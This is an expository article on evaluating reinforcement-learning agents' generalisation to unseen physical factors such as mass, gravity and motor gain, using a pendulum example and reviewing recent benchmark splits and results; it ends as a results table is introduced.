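# Testing whether reinforcement-learning agents generalise to unseen physical causal factors

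## Physical causal factors and what it means to generalise over them

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a stopping point, and the return is the total reward collected in that episode. A training run is the whole process by which a learning algorithm adjusts a policy to raise its return, and it can take millions of steps.

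For a long time, researchers mostly tested policies in the same environments they were trained in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with supervised learning, where the test data are normally separate from the training data, and points to policies that performed badly in even slightly adjusted environments. In a physical task, the adjustment is often a change in a quantity such as mass, damping, gravity or wind. An agent that can swing up a one-kilogram pendulum may fail with a two-kilogram one, and if it succeeds, there is more than one possible reason.

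### Contexts and the zero-shot objective

The standard description of a single task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function and a distribution over starting states. A contextual Markov decision process is a family of these, one for each value of a context c. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor introduced the name in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) for problems with a hidden static parameter. Their example was a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) had already described a closely related model, in which the parameters that govern the dynamics are drawn from a probability distribution at the start of each task instance and stay fixed until the next. For a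 physical task, the context is the values of all the physical factors, such as mass, gravity and damping, during one episode.

Kirk and colleagues treat the context c as a part of the state that never changes, so the probability of passing from (s, c) to (s′, c′) is zero whenever c′ differs from c. Their definition leaves open whether the agent observes c. If it does not, the agent lacks information it needs to predict the next state, even when it measures every position and velocity perfectly.

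The zero-shot objective is the expected return over a set of test contexts:

J(π) = E[ return of policy π in context c ], with c drawn from the test set

The learning algorithm may interact only with the training contexts, for a fixed number of steps, and the policy then runs in the test contexts with no further training. The policy can still adapt within an episode, because it may take the whole history of the episode as input. For example, an agent can push the pendulum in the first half-second and use the resulting acceleration to choose its later commands. It may not carry over what it learns from one test episode to the next.

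Treating context as fixed within an episode is a simplification. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives the example of a robot that steps off a paved path onto grass and meets new friction partway through an episode. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) studies training with contexts that change. Biedenkapp also distinguishes allogenic context, which the environment imposes, from autogenic context, which the agent's own behaviour alters, such as battery charge or actuator wear. Causal factors are allogenic because the agent cannot change them.

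### When a quantity counts as a causal factor

Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Curiosity*, define a causal factor by what happens when somebody sets its value from outside. Write h for the factor, v and v′ for any two different values of it, a for a fixed sequence of actions, and o for the trajectory, meaning the series of observations that results. Then h is a causal factor if there is an action sequence a for which

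p(o | do(h = v), a) ≠ p(o | do(h = v′), a)

In words, intervening on the factor changes the distribution of trajectories under that action sequence. The do-operator marks the intervention. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains that conditioning on h = v selects the cases in which h happens to be v, whereas do(h = v) forces h to take that value. For example, if all the heavy arms in a collection of robots have strong motors, comparing heavy arms with light ones also compares their motors. Changing only the mass in a simulator avoids this.

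The full definition also requires the trajectories to fall into clusters separated by more than a chosen distance ε. For example, lifting blocks with a fixed force separates those that rise from those that stay put. The definition requires a "unique" action sequence as well, which is stricter than the idea needs, since many different pushes would reveal a block's mass and one such sequence is enough.

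Whether a factor matters depends on the agent's behaviour. Friction with the ground, for example, has no effect on a body in the air or on one that the agent pulls straight up off the ground. Sontakke and colleagues represent this in the transition function with a selector, f(H, s, a), which returns the subset of the factors H that affects the step from state s under action a. Mass, shape, size and friction all affect the outcome when the agent pushes a block along the floor, but only mass determines whether the block leaves the ground when the agent grasps it cleanly and lifts.

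The policy partly determines which factors a test examines. In *GalilAI*, a follow-up on detecting changes that training did not cover, Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) warn that an agent can miss a change entirely if its policy never explores the part of the environment that changed. For example, a high return under a new friction coefficient is weak evidence that the agent generalises over friction if the robot spent most of the episode airborne.

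### A pendulum with five factors

A pendulum with a motor at its pivot is simple enough to work through completely. Girard (2023), in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, starts from the equation m l² θ″ − m g l sin θ = τ, where τ is the motor torque and θ is the angle from upright. Measure the angle from the hanging position instead, add a damping torque, write the motor torque as a gain times a command, and the result is

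θ″ = −(g/l) sin θ − (b/(m l²)) θ′ + (k/(m l²)) u

Here θ′ is the angular velocity, θ″ the angular acceleration, m the mass, l the length, g the gravitational acceleration and b the damping coefficient. The agent's command u lies between −1 and 1, and the motor gain k is the torque at full command. The task is to swing the pendulum from hanging to upright and keep it there.

A factor affects the motion only when a term containing it is nonzero. Gravity exerts no torque when the pendulum hangs straight down or stands upright, because sin θ is then zero. Damping has no effect at zero speed, and motor gain has none at zero command. Mass appears only in the damping and motor terms, so without damping or motor torque the equation reduces to θ″ = −(g/l) sin θ. A one-kilogram and a ten-kilogram pendulum then swing identically, and observation cannot distinguish them. Mass is still a causal factor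 by the definition, because a nonzero command makes the two move differently.

Once the motor runs, mass affects the motion only in combination with other factors. The five factors enter the equation through three coefficients, so two contexts that have the same values for all three produce the same motion from the same starting state under the same commands.

| Setting | m (kg) | l (m) | g (m/s²) | b (N m s) | k (N m) | g/l | b/(m l²) | k/(m l²) |
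|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Mass doubled | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Motor gain halved | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Mass, damping and gain doubled | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Length and gravity doubled, damping and gain times four | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0.4 | 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 |

The last two rows reproduce the default exactly. A test set made up of such changes would look varied on paper and would test nothing. (Equal motion gives equal return only if the reward depends on angle, speed and command. A reward that charges for torque in newton metres penalises the stronger motor more for the same movement.)

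Girard demonstrates a looser kind of equivalence, in which policies agree after a change of scale. Girard numerically computed optimal swing-up policies for a regular pendulum, one twice as long and one twice as heavy, each under three combinations of torque limit and cost weight. Whenever the torque limit and cost weight grew in proportion to m g l, the largest torque that gravity can exert, the three pendulums shared one policy up to small numerical errors, with torque expressed as a fraction of m g l and speed as a fraction of the natural frequency √(g/l). The heavy pendulum with its stronger motor needs exactly the same commands u as the regular one. The long pendulum performs the same manoeuvre more slowly, by a factor of √2, so a policy that takes speed in radians per second has to adjust.

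An agent that observes angle and speed and has a record of its own commands can infer only the three coefficients, provided its movement is varied enough. It cannot recover the mass without also knowing the length and either the motor gain or the damping. An agent trained with one length and one motor has that information implicitly, as long as those values stay the same at test time.

Sontakke and colleagues describe in the GalilAI paper how this goes wrong: a broken actuator makes a light block seem heavy. The pendulum version is instructive. Take an agent that trained on many masses, with one healthy motor and no damping, and then halve the motor gain. Every observation now matches a pendulum of twice the mass. An agent that infers mass from the motion will get the mass wrong, yet its commands will be right, because the two contexts call for the same commands. Success on a factor that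 never varied in training therefore need not involve anything learned about that factor. (With damping the match is only approximate, as the second and third rows of the table show.)

*Crossing The Gap* (2020) reports a related difficulty in simulated robot tasks. The experimenters recorded 50 trajectories of a reaching task under each of three very different sets of physical parameters, and one of the learned identification modules barely separated the three sets. The paper suggests that inferring dynamics from states and actions is ill-posed, since different parameter combinations may produce the same behaviour. A poorly trained module could also give this result, so the experiment does not confirm that explanation, whereas the pendulum's equation shows that different parameter combinations do produce the same behaviour there.

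### Three explanations of success on a new value

Suppose an agent trains on pendulums of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 kg and then earns a high return at 1.2 kg.

The agent may have learned how mass acts, in which case its commands depend on the mass, or on the coefficients that mass affects, as the equation requires. A heavier pendulum needs a larger command for the same motor-driven acceleration, and the agent's commands follow that relation even at masses it did not encounter in training. "Knowledge" of a factor means this dependence and does not imply understanding in the human sense.

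The agent may instead be recalling a similar training environment. An agent with separate behaviours fitted to the three training masses could match 1.2 kg to the 1 kg pendulum and repeat what worked there. If the training values lie close together, this can score nearly as well as using knowledge of the factor. In *Causal Curiosity*, an agent without any representation of the factors trained on blocks of 0.1 to 0.5 kg and did poorly on blocks of 0.7 and 0.75 kg. Sontakke and colleagues took this as a sign that memorised behaviour transfers badly, but the result fits equally well with an agent that had settled on one compromise behaviour for every mass.

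A single policy may also work for every mass without using the mass. One example is to always push at full command in the direction of motion. The motor then adds energy at the rate k|θ′| while damping removes it at the rate b θ′², so the energy grows as long as the speed stays below k/b, whatever the mass. With the default values that limit is 50 radians per second, and the swing-up needs only about 6. After an initial nudge, the same rule brings a light or a heavy pendulum to the top, though the heavy one takes more swings.

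Keeping the pendulum upright is less forgiving. Consider a rule that opposes small deviations from upright with strength K and adds a term that slows the motion. The motor overcomes gravity only if kK exceeds mgl, where k is the gain, m the mass, g gravity and l the length. With K = 4 and the default gain, length and gravity, this rule balances every pendulum lighter than 2 kg and drops every heavier one. Tests at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 kg would show perfect transfer, even though the policy contains no information about mass.

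Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, observed this kind of tolerance. They computed a policy for one simulated pendulum and applied it unchanged in contexts whose torque limits ran from a tenth of the original to ten times as much. Where more torque was available, the reward stayed at its original level because the policy never used the excess. A higher torque limit differs in this respect from a higher gain k, which would strengthen every command. Beyond some point, even the best policy stops changing as the limit rises. In one set of Girard's calculations, the limit had almost no influence once it exceeded about 2.5 times m g l. Tests in that region therefore can't show whether an agent has learned to account for the torque limit.

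At the other extreme, no single policy works in every context. Biedenkapp gives a toy case in which action and context are each 0 or 1 and the reward is 1 only when they differ. Any fixed action is right in one context and wrong in the other, so without information about the context the agent can only guess. A pendulum motor wired backwards, with k negative, would have much the same effect.

Ordinary changes of mass, length and gravity lie somewhere in between. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) varied these three factors on a simulated pendulum, singly and in every combination. In every configuration, policies that received the true context or a learned estimate of it scored markedly better than a policy without it. This is evidence against one fixed policy being as good as any other on this task. The policies may still have relied on recall, because a policy can use the context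 as a label to look up the nearest training environment.

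## Choosing which factor values to train on and which to hold out

An agent that recalls its nearest training environment will do well in any test context that is similar to a training context. What we can conclude from a high return therefore depends on which contexts the experimenter uses for training and which they hold out for testing.

Kirk and colleagues formalise the choice with two subsets of the full set of contexts, one for training and one for testing. A context c with probability p(c) in the full set has probability p(c)/Z in a subset that contains it, where Z is the sum of p over the subset. Contexts outside the subset have probability zero. Their scheme lets a learning algorithm adjust how often it trains in each training context, for instance by running more episodes with heavy pendulums if the agent does poorly on them.

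Physical factors such as mass and gravity suit this kind of experiment better than many other sources of variety because their values have an order, which lets an experimenter separate interpolation from extrapolation. This is not possible with the levels in Procgen, a suite of computer games that generates each level from a numbered seed. The standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full distribution, but the seeds have no meaningful order, so no test level lies between two training levels or beyond them. Kirk and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks combine generated levels with controllable factors, because generation alone limits how precise an experiment can be.

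### A grid of mass and gravity

Kirk and colleagues distinguish interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations of familiar values. They also distinguish changes in one factor from changes in several. A small grid shows how these differ. Multiplying the default pendulum's mass and gravity each by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5 or 1.75 gives 49 contexts. The agent trains on a cross of nine contexts, in which at most one multiplier differs from 1 and both are from 0.5 to 1.5.

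| Gravity ↓ / Mass → | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | EE | E | E | E | E | E | EE |
| 1.5 | E | C | C | T | C | C | E |
| 1.25 | E | C | C | T | C | C | E |
| 1 | E | T | T | T | T | T | E |
| 0.75 | E | C | C | T | C | C | E |
| 0.5 | E | C | C | T | C | C | E |
| 0.25 | EE | E | E | E | E | E | EE |

T marks the 9 training contexts, C the 16 unseen combinations, E the 20 contexts with one factor outside its training range, and EE the 4 contexts with both outside.

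The mildest test, which has no cell on this grid, uses an unseen value inside the range of one factor, such as a mass multiplier of 1.1 at normal gravity, with a training context close by on either side. The closer those contexts are, the milder the test. If the experimenter instead draws a fresh mass between 0.5 and 1.5 kg for each of 1,000 training episodes, a new mass from the same range lies on average about half a gram from the nearest one used in training. An agent that only recalls its training environments would perform almost as well with the new mass. Leaving a gap in the middle of the range, say from 0.9 to 1.1 kg, makes interpolation a more serious test.

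An unseen combination is harder, because the agent has trained on each value separately but never on the two together. The torque that holds the pendulum at a fixed angle is proportional to m × g, where m and g are the mass and gravity multipliers. Suppose a false rule replaces m × g with m + g − 1. The two expressions differ by (m − 1)(g − 1), which is zero whenever either multiplier equals 1, so they agree in all nine training contexts. At half mass and half gravity, the true torque is a quarter of the default, while the false rule gives zero. An agent that receives both multipliers as input could learn either rule from the cross, and only testing on the C cells would show which. Kirk and colleagues use "systematicity", a term from language research, for the ability to recombine known parts and rules, and give the example of stacking blocks in new configurations.

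When a held-out value lies outside the training range, the agent has training values on only one side of it and must extrapolate. At full command, the motor alone accelerates the default pendulum at 5 rad/s², and a pendulum with mass multiplier m at 5/m. This acceleration rises from 6.7 to 10 as the multiplier falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Extending that trend in a straight line gives 13.3 at 0.25, but the true value is 20. On the heavy side, the same procedure predicts 2.7 at 1.75, where the true value is 2.9. For this relation, the light pendulum is therefore much harder to extrapolate to, even though 0.25 and 1.75 are equally far from the training range. Spacing the values by equal ratios instead of equal differences reduces the imbalance.

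Only 4 of the 20 E cells keep the other factor at 1. The remaining 16 are new combinations as well as extrapolations, so a failure there could come from either. These include the four corners, where neither value occurred in training. Reporting the E cells at normal gravity separately would show whether the agent extrapolates over mass alone.

A change in a factor that was constant during training falls outside the grid. The motor gain was the same in every training context, so training gave the agent no evidence of what a different gain would do. Besides the broken actuator, Sontakke and colleagues give the example in the GalilAI paper of a landing controller that misclassifies a failed engine as a strong crosswind and increases the fuel flow.

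This order, from unseen values to changed constants, ranks tests by how much the training contexts leave undetermined, but a later test is not always harder than an earlier one. For example, an undamped pendulum with half the default motor gain and half the default mass moves exactly like the default pendulum, so the commands the agent learned in training work just as well.

A good score across the held-out contexts also doesn't show that an agent has learned about the factors. The fixed balancing rule with strength K = 4, which ignores both factors, keeps the pendulum upright whenever m × g is below 2. It therefore succeeds in all nine training contexts, 15 of the 16 unseen combinations, 16 of the 20 contexts with one factor out of range, and 3 of the 4 corners. Its held-out score is 34 of 40, or 85 per cent. All six failures have both multipliers above 1, which is obvious in a table of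 individual contexts but can't be seen from the average.

### Ranges, convex hulls and conflicting labels

One way to separate interpolation from extrapolation is to check whether a test context lies inside or outside the convex hull of the training contexts, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For a single factor, the hull is the range of training values. With two factors, this method can give counterintuitive results.

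Suppose an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 at gravity 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 at friction 1. The training contexts form an L, and their convex hull is the triangle between the two tips and the corner. The context (0.8, 0.8) is inside the triangle. The context (0.5, 0.5) is outside, because the coordinates of every point in the triangle add up to at least 1.5. Both contexts combine friction and gravity values that are within the training ranges but never occurred together in training. The hull of the cross on the mass–gravity grid is a diamond, and only 4 of the 16 unseen combinations touch it. The other 12 are outside it, even though their mass and gravity values are all within the training ranges.

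The hull also depends on the scale of measurement. On an ordinary scale, (0.72, 0.72) lies outside the triangle, since the sum is 1.44. If the experimenter records the logarithms of friction and gravity, the condition is that friction times gravity must be at least 0.5, and the same physical context lies inside, with a product of 0.518. Checking each factor against its own range gives the same answer on either scale, takes one comparison per factor and separates unseen combinations from extrapolation. Per-factor ranges are therefore the clearer criterion. They don't show how sparsely the training contexts fill the box enclosed by the ranges, so a published test should list the training contexts too.

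Sontakke and colleagues instead classify transfer by which factors change. Transfer is in-task if every factor that stayed fixed in training keeps its training value, and out-of-task if at least one of those factors changes. For an agent that learned to lift cubes of varying mass and size, they class an unseen combination of mass and size as in-task and a broken actuator as out-of-task.

Their definition of in-task sets no limit on the values of the varied factors. All 40 held-out cells of the grid are in-task, including the corners, and so would be a pendulum with a hundred times the default mass. But their explanation of how an agent might tell the cases apart assumes a narrower range, because they expect an in-task block to behave much like the training blocks, and a far heavier block would not. In-task means only that no constant factor has changed, so an in-task test may still be far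 from training.

Kirk and colleagues instead classify tests by whether they use the training distribution, so a test on the unseen mass–size combination can fall into either category. If the experimenter draws mass and size independently for each training episode and a pair never comes up by chance, a test on that pair is still in-distribution. If the experimenter excludes the pair on purpose, its training probability is zero and the test is out-of-distribution. The cell with half mass and half gravity is thus in-task by GalilAI's definition and out-of-distribution by the survey's. Both labels are correct, but a reader can't learn from either one which values the agent met in training.

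### Two recent splits and their results

In *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on masses and friction coefficients well outside the training range. Offline meta-reinforcement learning trains one agent on recordings from many tasks, which then adapts to a new task using a small sample of that task's transitions. An encoder compresses the sample into a list of numbers, called a latent code, and the policy chooses actions based on the current state and this code.

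Jeong and colleagues identify a weakness in the policy. However good the encoder is, a body heavier than any in training can produce a code unlike any the policy has trained on. Their method, PLATO, creates such codes during training by pushing existing codes away from their centre. Ten learned models then predict two to five steps of motion under each new code, and the policy trains on these predicted steps with weight 1/(1 + λu), where u measures how much the models' predictions differ and λ sets how strongly that difference counts. The policy therefore learns less from steps where the predictions differ more.

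Four of their test environments change the physics of a simulated one-legged hopper or two-legged walker. Each environment multiplies either body mass (together with inertia) or ground friction by 1.5^λ, with 40 evenly spaced exponents λ from −2 to 2. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the weight.) The multipliers run from 0.44 to 2.25, with a constant ratio between neighbouring values. The 20 training tasks occupy the central band, from 0.66 to 1.52. The 10 test tasks come from two outer bands, 0.44 to 0.53 and 1.95 to 2.25, and the 10 tasks between the training and test bands are unused. The most extreme test values are a factor of about 1.5 beyond the training range in either direction. Only one factor varies in each environment, so the split cleanly tests single-factor extrapolation but does not test combinations of factors.

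The returns below are means and standard deviations over five training seeds. The last column shows the best return among the five other methods in the main comparison.

| Environment | PLATO, training tasks | PLATO, out of range | Best other method, out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass | 584 ± 12 | 508 ± 26 | 494 ± 59 |
| Hopper, friction | 526 ± 42 | 369 ± 29 | 366 ± 31 |
| Walker, mass | 507 ± 53 | 401 ± 54 | 366 ± 27 |
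| Walker, friction | 682 ± 18 | 649 ± 27 | 454 ± 74 |

PLATO has the highest out-of-range average in every row. On the hopper, the margins are smaller than the spread between seeds, so they are weak evidence of an advantage. The clear success is the walker with altered friction, where the margin is large and PLATO loses only about 5 per cent of its training-task return, compared with 30 per cent on the hopper with altered friction.

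Kirk and colleagues call such a loss the generalisation gap, which is the return in the training contexts minus the return in the test contexts. They caution that a small gap can mislead, because a policy that acts at random may score equally badly in both sets, and because the test set may happen to be easier. Their caution applies to the walker with altered mass, where three of the five other methods scored slightly higher outside the training range than inside it. One of them, FOCAL, averaged 270 on the training tasks and 340 on the test tasks. The differences are within the spread between seeds, but the extreme masses evidently did not make the task much harder for these policies.

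Results from the same environment also cast doubt on part of the explanation for PLATO's gains. The method assumes that out-of-range tasks produce codes farther from the centre than training tasks do. Jeong and colleagues found this in three of the four environments they checked. In the fourth, the walker with altered mass, the out-of-range codes were only 0.87 times as far from the centre as the training codes, but PLATO still had the best average. They attribute its success there to the weighting by disagreement.

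PLATO also uses more information about the test task than a strict zero-shot test allows. Its weights stay fixed at test time, but its encoder first processes a batch of transitions from the test task, produced by agents trained in that task. MerPO, an older method that Jeong and colleagues compare in a separate experiment, goes further and retrains its policy on the test task's data. On the hopper with altered mass, MerPO averaged 516 and PLATO 508, but the scores come from different kinds of test because only MerPO was retrained.

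An additional experiment with a simulated robot arm shows how strongly a result can depend on the distance between held-out and training values. The experiment varied the position of a target, which changes the reward but not the physics. PLATO reached the target in 60 per cent of episodes on the training positions and in 53 per cent on held-out positions just outside them. At the corners of the workspace, about 1.9 times as far out as the training region, no method exceeded 10 per cent. Reporting that the agent "extrapolates" would be accurate for the nearer positions but badly wrong for the corners.

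In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) varied many factors at once. Their agent estimates the dynamics during the episode by fitting recent transitions with a weighted sum of learned functions, then passes the weights to the policy. A separate component, the shield, samples several possible actions, predicts where each would lead and discards those that come too close to breaking a safety rule. The safety margin widens when recent predictions have been inaccurate.

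In one experiment, Kwon and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a speed limit as the safety rule. They varied 14 factors, including friction, body segment lengths and motor gear ratios. They multiplied each factor by values from 0.7 to 1.3 in training, and from 0.4 to 0.7 and 1.3 to 1.6 in testing. Their agent balanced return and rule violations better than a baseline that received the true factor values, in both training and testing.

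These test bands begin where the training band ends, so an average over them mixes values that are almost the same as training values, such as a multiplier of 1.31, with distant ones, such as 0.4. Jeong and colleagues avoid this by leaving a gap between the training and test values. If Kwon and colleagues drew all 14 factors from the outer bands, as their description suggests, no test context isolates a single factor, so a failure could not be traced to one.

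The main experiments, with simulated wheeled and point-like robots that must avoid hazards, changed even more between training and test. In training, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 times their defaults. At test, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5 times, and the environments contained more obstacles. Across four tasks and three training seeds, the full method again achieved competitive returns with few violations. The extra obstacles make the safety test harder, but they also make it less clear how well the agents generalise to unseen physics, since a drop in return might come from the obstacles or the physics.

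The comparison also doesn't show how much the agent learned about the factors. Kwon and colleagues explain that the shield stays reliable in new contexts because its logic, which includes keeping away from obstacles, holds in all of them. That is a sound reason to use a shield, but it also means that the same behaviour works when the factors change. Their test of the dynamics model addresses the question more directly. They trained the model on 1,000 episodes from the training range and measured its errors on 200 episodes from outside that range. It predicted the next state about as accurately as two models that received the true factor values. The estimated weights were therefore nearly as useful for prediction as the true values, although all three models might still have extrapolated poorly.

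### Why tuning needs its own contexts

Hyperparameters are settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate or the size of the network. Experimenters choose them by trying several values and comparing results. They also choose when to stop training and which version of a method to publish. If they base these choices on returns in the test contexts, those contexts have influenced the agent, even though it never trained in them.

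Part of the damage comes from chance. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, with a true average return of 500, and the measured averages vary around it with a standard error of 25. The highest of the 20 measurements will be about 547 on average, even though that setting is no better than the others. On a fresh set of test contexts, it would average about 500.

Tuning can also fit the agent to the particular contexts in the test. The fixed balancing rule described earlier failed in 6 of the 40 held-out contexts, but raising its strength K from 4 to 6.2 makes it balance the pendulum in all 49 cells of the grid. An experimenter who found this value by watching the failures could report perfect extrapolation over mass and gravity from a rule that uses neither. The stronger rule may well be a better controller, but its score is no longer evidence about contexts the designer had not seen. Kirk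 and colleagues give a related warning that an algorithm tested in a single context can become specialised to it and do badly in similar ones.

PLATO has a setting that controls how far it pushes its latent codes outward, and Jeong and colleagues used values from 0.1 for the hopper to 1.5 for some other robots. In one environment, a four-legged robot had to reach test targets that were farther away than the training targets and in different directions. In a sensitivity study, the largest push gave a substantially higher return on these test targets than smaller ones did. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to where the held-out targets lay. If so, the best setting depends on the location of the test tasks, and choosing it from those test results would give the method information about the test.

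Tuning only on the training contexts keeps test information out of the choice of settings, but it can favour an agent that generalises poorly. A setting that fits each training mass very closely may score best on those masses but worst on a new one. Kwon and colleagues used only training curves to choose one learning rate, which controls how quickly the penalty for unsafe behaviour grows, so that rate may not be the best outside the training range.

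The remedy is a third set of contexts, the validation set, which is excluded from both training and the final results. It should contain the same kind of change as the test. If the test uses unseen combinations on the grid, an experimenter could set aside the mass–gravity pairs (0.5, 0.75), (0.75, 1.5), (1.25, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.25). These pairs include each off-default value of each factor once and leave the other 12 combinations for the test.

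Extrapolation needs more care, because validating outside the training range reveals something about that region. One solution is to place the validation values between the training and test bands. The ten tasks that Jeong and colleagues left unused would suit this. The claim should then be that the agent extrapolates beyond both the training and validation values. Another solution is to rehearse the extrapolation on a smaller scale by training on multipliers from 0.75 to 1.25 and tuning on 0.5 and 1.5. The experimenter then fixes every setting, retrains on the full range from 0.5 to 1.5, and tests once at 0.25 and 1.75.

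When the test changes a factor that was constant during training, such as motor gain, even one validation context with a different motor gain would give the designer evidence about the factor that was supposed to stay hidden. The experimenter can instead tune on changes in another constant factor, such as damping, and keep the motor gain at its training value until the final test.

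## Checking that the test demands new behaviour, and choosing what to compare with

A factor value can lie far outside the training range and still make a poor test. If the behaviour an agent learned in training also works at the new value, the agent can succeed without any knowledge of the factor. If no policy can succeed at that value, every agent fails and the results do not distinguish between them. Useful test values lie between these extremes, and for a simple system we can estimate them from the equations of motion.

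### When the motor becomes too weak

Suppose, for example, that an undamped pendulum is 1 m long, gravity is 9.8 m/s² and the motor's maximum torque is 12 N m. Gravity's torque is greatest when the pendulum is horizontal, where it equals m g l, or 9.8 N m per kilogram of mass. The motor can match this up to a mass of 12/9.8, or about 1.22 kg. Below that mass, it can lift the pendulum directly to upright, however slowly.

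A heavier pendulum can still reach the top in a single movement if it has enough speed to carry it past the horizontal. Suppose it starts at rest, hanging down, and the motor pushes at full torque in one direction. After the pendulum has turned through θ radians, the motor has supplied 12θ joules and the climb has used 9.8m(1 − cos θ). The pendulum stops if the energy used reaches the energy supplied. The ratio (1 − cos θ)/θ has a maximum of about 0.725, at 134 degrees, so the push succeeds as long as 9.8m × 0.725 is less than 12, which means m must be below about 1.69 kg. Above this second limit, the pendulum must first swing the other way to gain energy. The same calculation with one preliminary swing gives a third limit of about 2.90 kg.

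| Mass (kg) | Maximum torque ÷ m g l | Simplest way to reach upright |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.22 | 1 or more | Slow, direct lift |
| 1.22 to 1.69 | 0.72 to 1 | One push at full torque |
| 1.69 to 2.90 | 0.42 to 0.72 | One preliminary swing, then a push |
| Above 2.90 | Below 0.42 | Two or more preliminary swings |

Descriptions of the task often mention only the first limit. For example, *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) describes swing-up as non-trivial when the maximum torque is below m g l, because the pendulum must then swing several times to build momentum. The second row of the table is an exception to this for a pendulum that starts at rest at the bottom.

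A small change in mass across one of these limits can matter more than a large change elsewhere. A direct lift is possible at both 0.4 kg and 1.2 kg, a threefold difference. A single push works at 1.6 kg but not at 1.8 kg, which is only an eighth heavier. At 1.8 kg, the push raises the pendulum to about 103 degrees before it falls back.

Even so, a new manoeuvre does not always require a new policy. The rule described earlier, pushing at full command in the direction of motion, lifts the 1.6 kg pendulum in one movement. When the 1.8 kg pendulum falls back, the rule reverses the torque, and the failed push becomes the preliminary swing. An agent that happened to learn this rule at 1 kg would still succeed above the limit without any information about mass. The equations can therefore suggest where to test, but the experimenter still has to take a policy learned at the training values and run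 it at the new value to find out whether it fails.

The limits also depend on the rest of the set-up. The pendulum in *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control* (2026) has a mass of 1 kg, almost the same length and gravity as here, and a maximum torque of only 3 N m. It needs several swings at its default mass. If we ignore its slight damping, a single push would work only below about 0.42 kg, so test masses from 0.5 to 2 kg would all need preliminary swings.

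Whether a new torque limit demands new behaviour also depends on the reward. As described earlier, Girard found that raising an already high torque limit barely changes the best policy. The same happens at lower limits if the reward penalises torque heavily, because the best policy then rarely reaches the limit. If the penalty is very light, the best policy nearly always uses full torque in one direction or the other, and moderate changes in the penalty make little difference.

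At very high masses the task becomes impossible. With the 12 N m motor, no policy can swing a 40 kg pendulum upright in a ten-second episode. Raising it that far takes 784 joules. Until the pendulum has that much energy, its speed cannot exceed 6.26 radians per second, so the motor supplies at most 75 watts, or about 750 joules in ten seconds. Even an agent that had learned exactly how mass acts would fail this test, as would every other agent.

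### When one policy can serve every context

Simulated robots are usually too complicated for such calculations. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, instead sort their test environments by whether a single policy can do well in all contexts. Write J_c(π) for the expected return of policy π in context c, rescaled using fixed upper and lower bounds for the environment, and π*_c for the best policy in that context. A set of contexts is non-overlapping if there is some ε > 0 such that every policy π that uses only the current state satisfies

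max over c of [ J_c(π*_c) − J_c(π) ] ≥ ε

In words, every such policy falls short of the best by at least ε in some context. Otherwise, the contexts are overlapping.

Taken literally, this definition would make most physical variation non-overlapping. The best policies for a 1 kg and a 1.1 kg pendulum differ slightly, so any single policy loses at least a little return on one of them, and a small enough ε satisfies the definition. A usable version would fix ε in advance, say at 5 per cent of the return range. Benad and colleagues call their definition conceptual. In practice, they assign the labels by checking how well policies without context information perform and whether the contexts require incompatible actions.

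Their clearest non-overlapping case is actuator inversion, in which a hidden switch reverses the effect of every command, like the pendulum motor wired backwards. Benad and colleagues prove that a policy limited to the current state cannot perform well on average across both directions if reversing its commands also reverses its progress. A policy with memory can overcome this limit by trying a command and observing the result.

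The benchmark also includes environments that swap two motors and others that vary only ordinary physical factors such as gravity, friction and actuator strength. Each experiment uses three non-overlapping sets of 20 contexts. The training and "eval-in" sets come from the same ranges, and the "eval-out" set comes from outside them. In one environment, for instance, mass and friction each range from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, and from 0.1 to 0.5 or 1.5 to 2.0 in eval-out.

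Both motor directions occur in all three sets, so when a motor is inverted, only the other factor leaves its training range. Success in eval-out requires the agent to recognise a motor direction it met in training and to cope with an unfamiliar mass or length. It does not show that the agent could handle an inversion it had never met.

Benad and colleagues' method, DMA\*-SH, infers the context from recent transitions. An encoder compresses them into eight numbers, and a hypernetwork (a network that produces weights for other networks) turns these numbers into weights for small modules in the policy, the value function and a model that predicts the next change of state. Only the prediction error trains the encoder and hypernetwork. Because the inferred context changes the policy's weights, the policy can reverse its response to a state when the motor direction reverses.

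The scores below combine all three sets of contexts and ten training seeds, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

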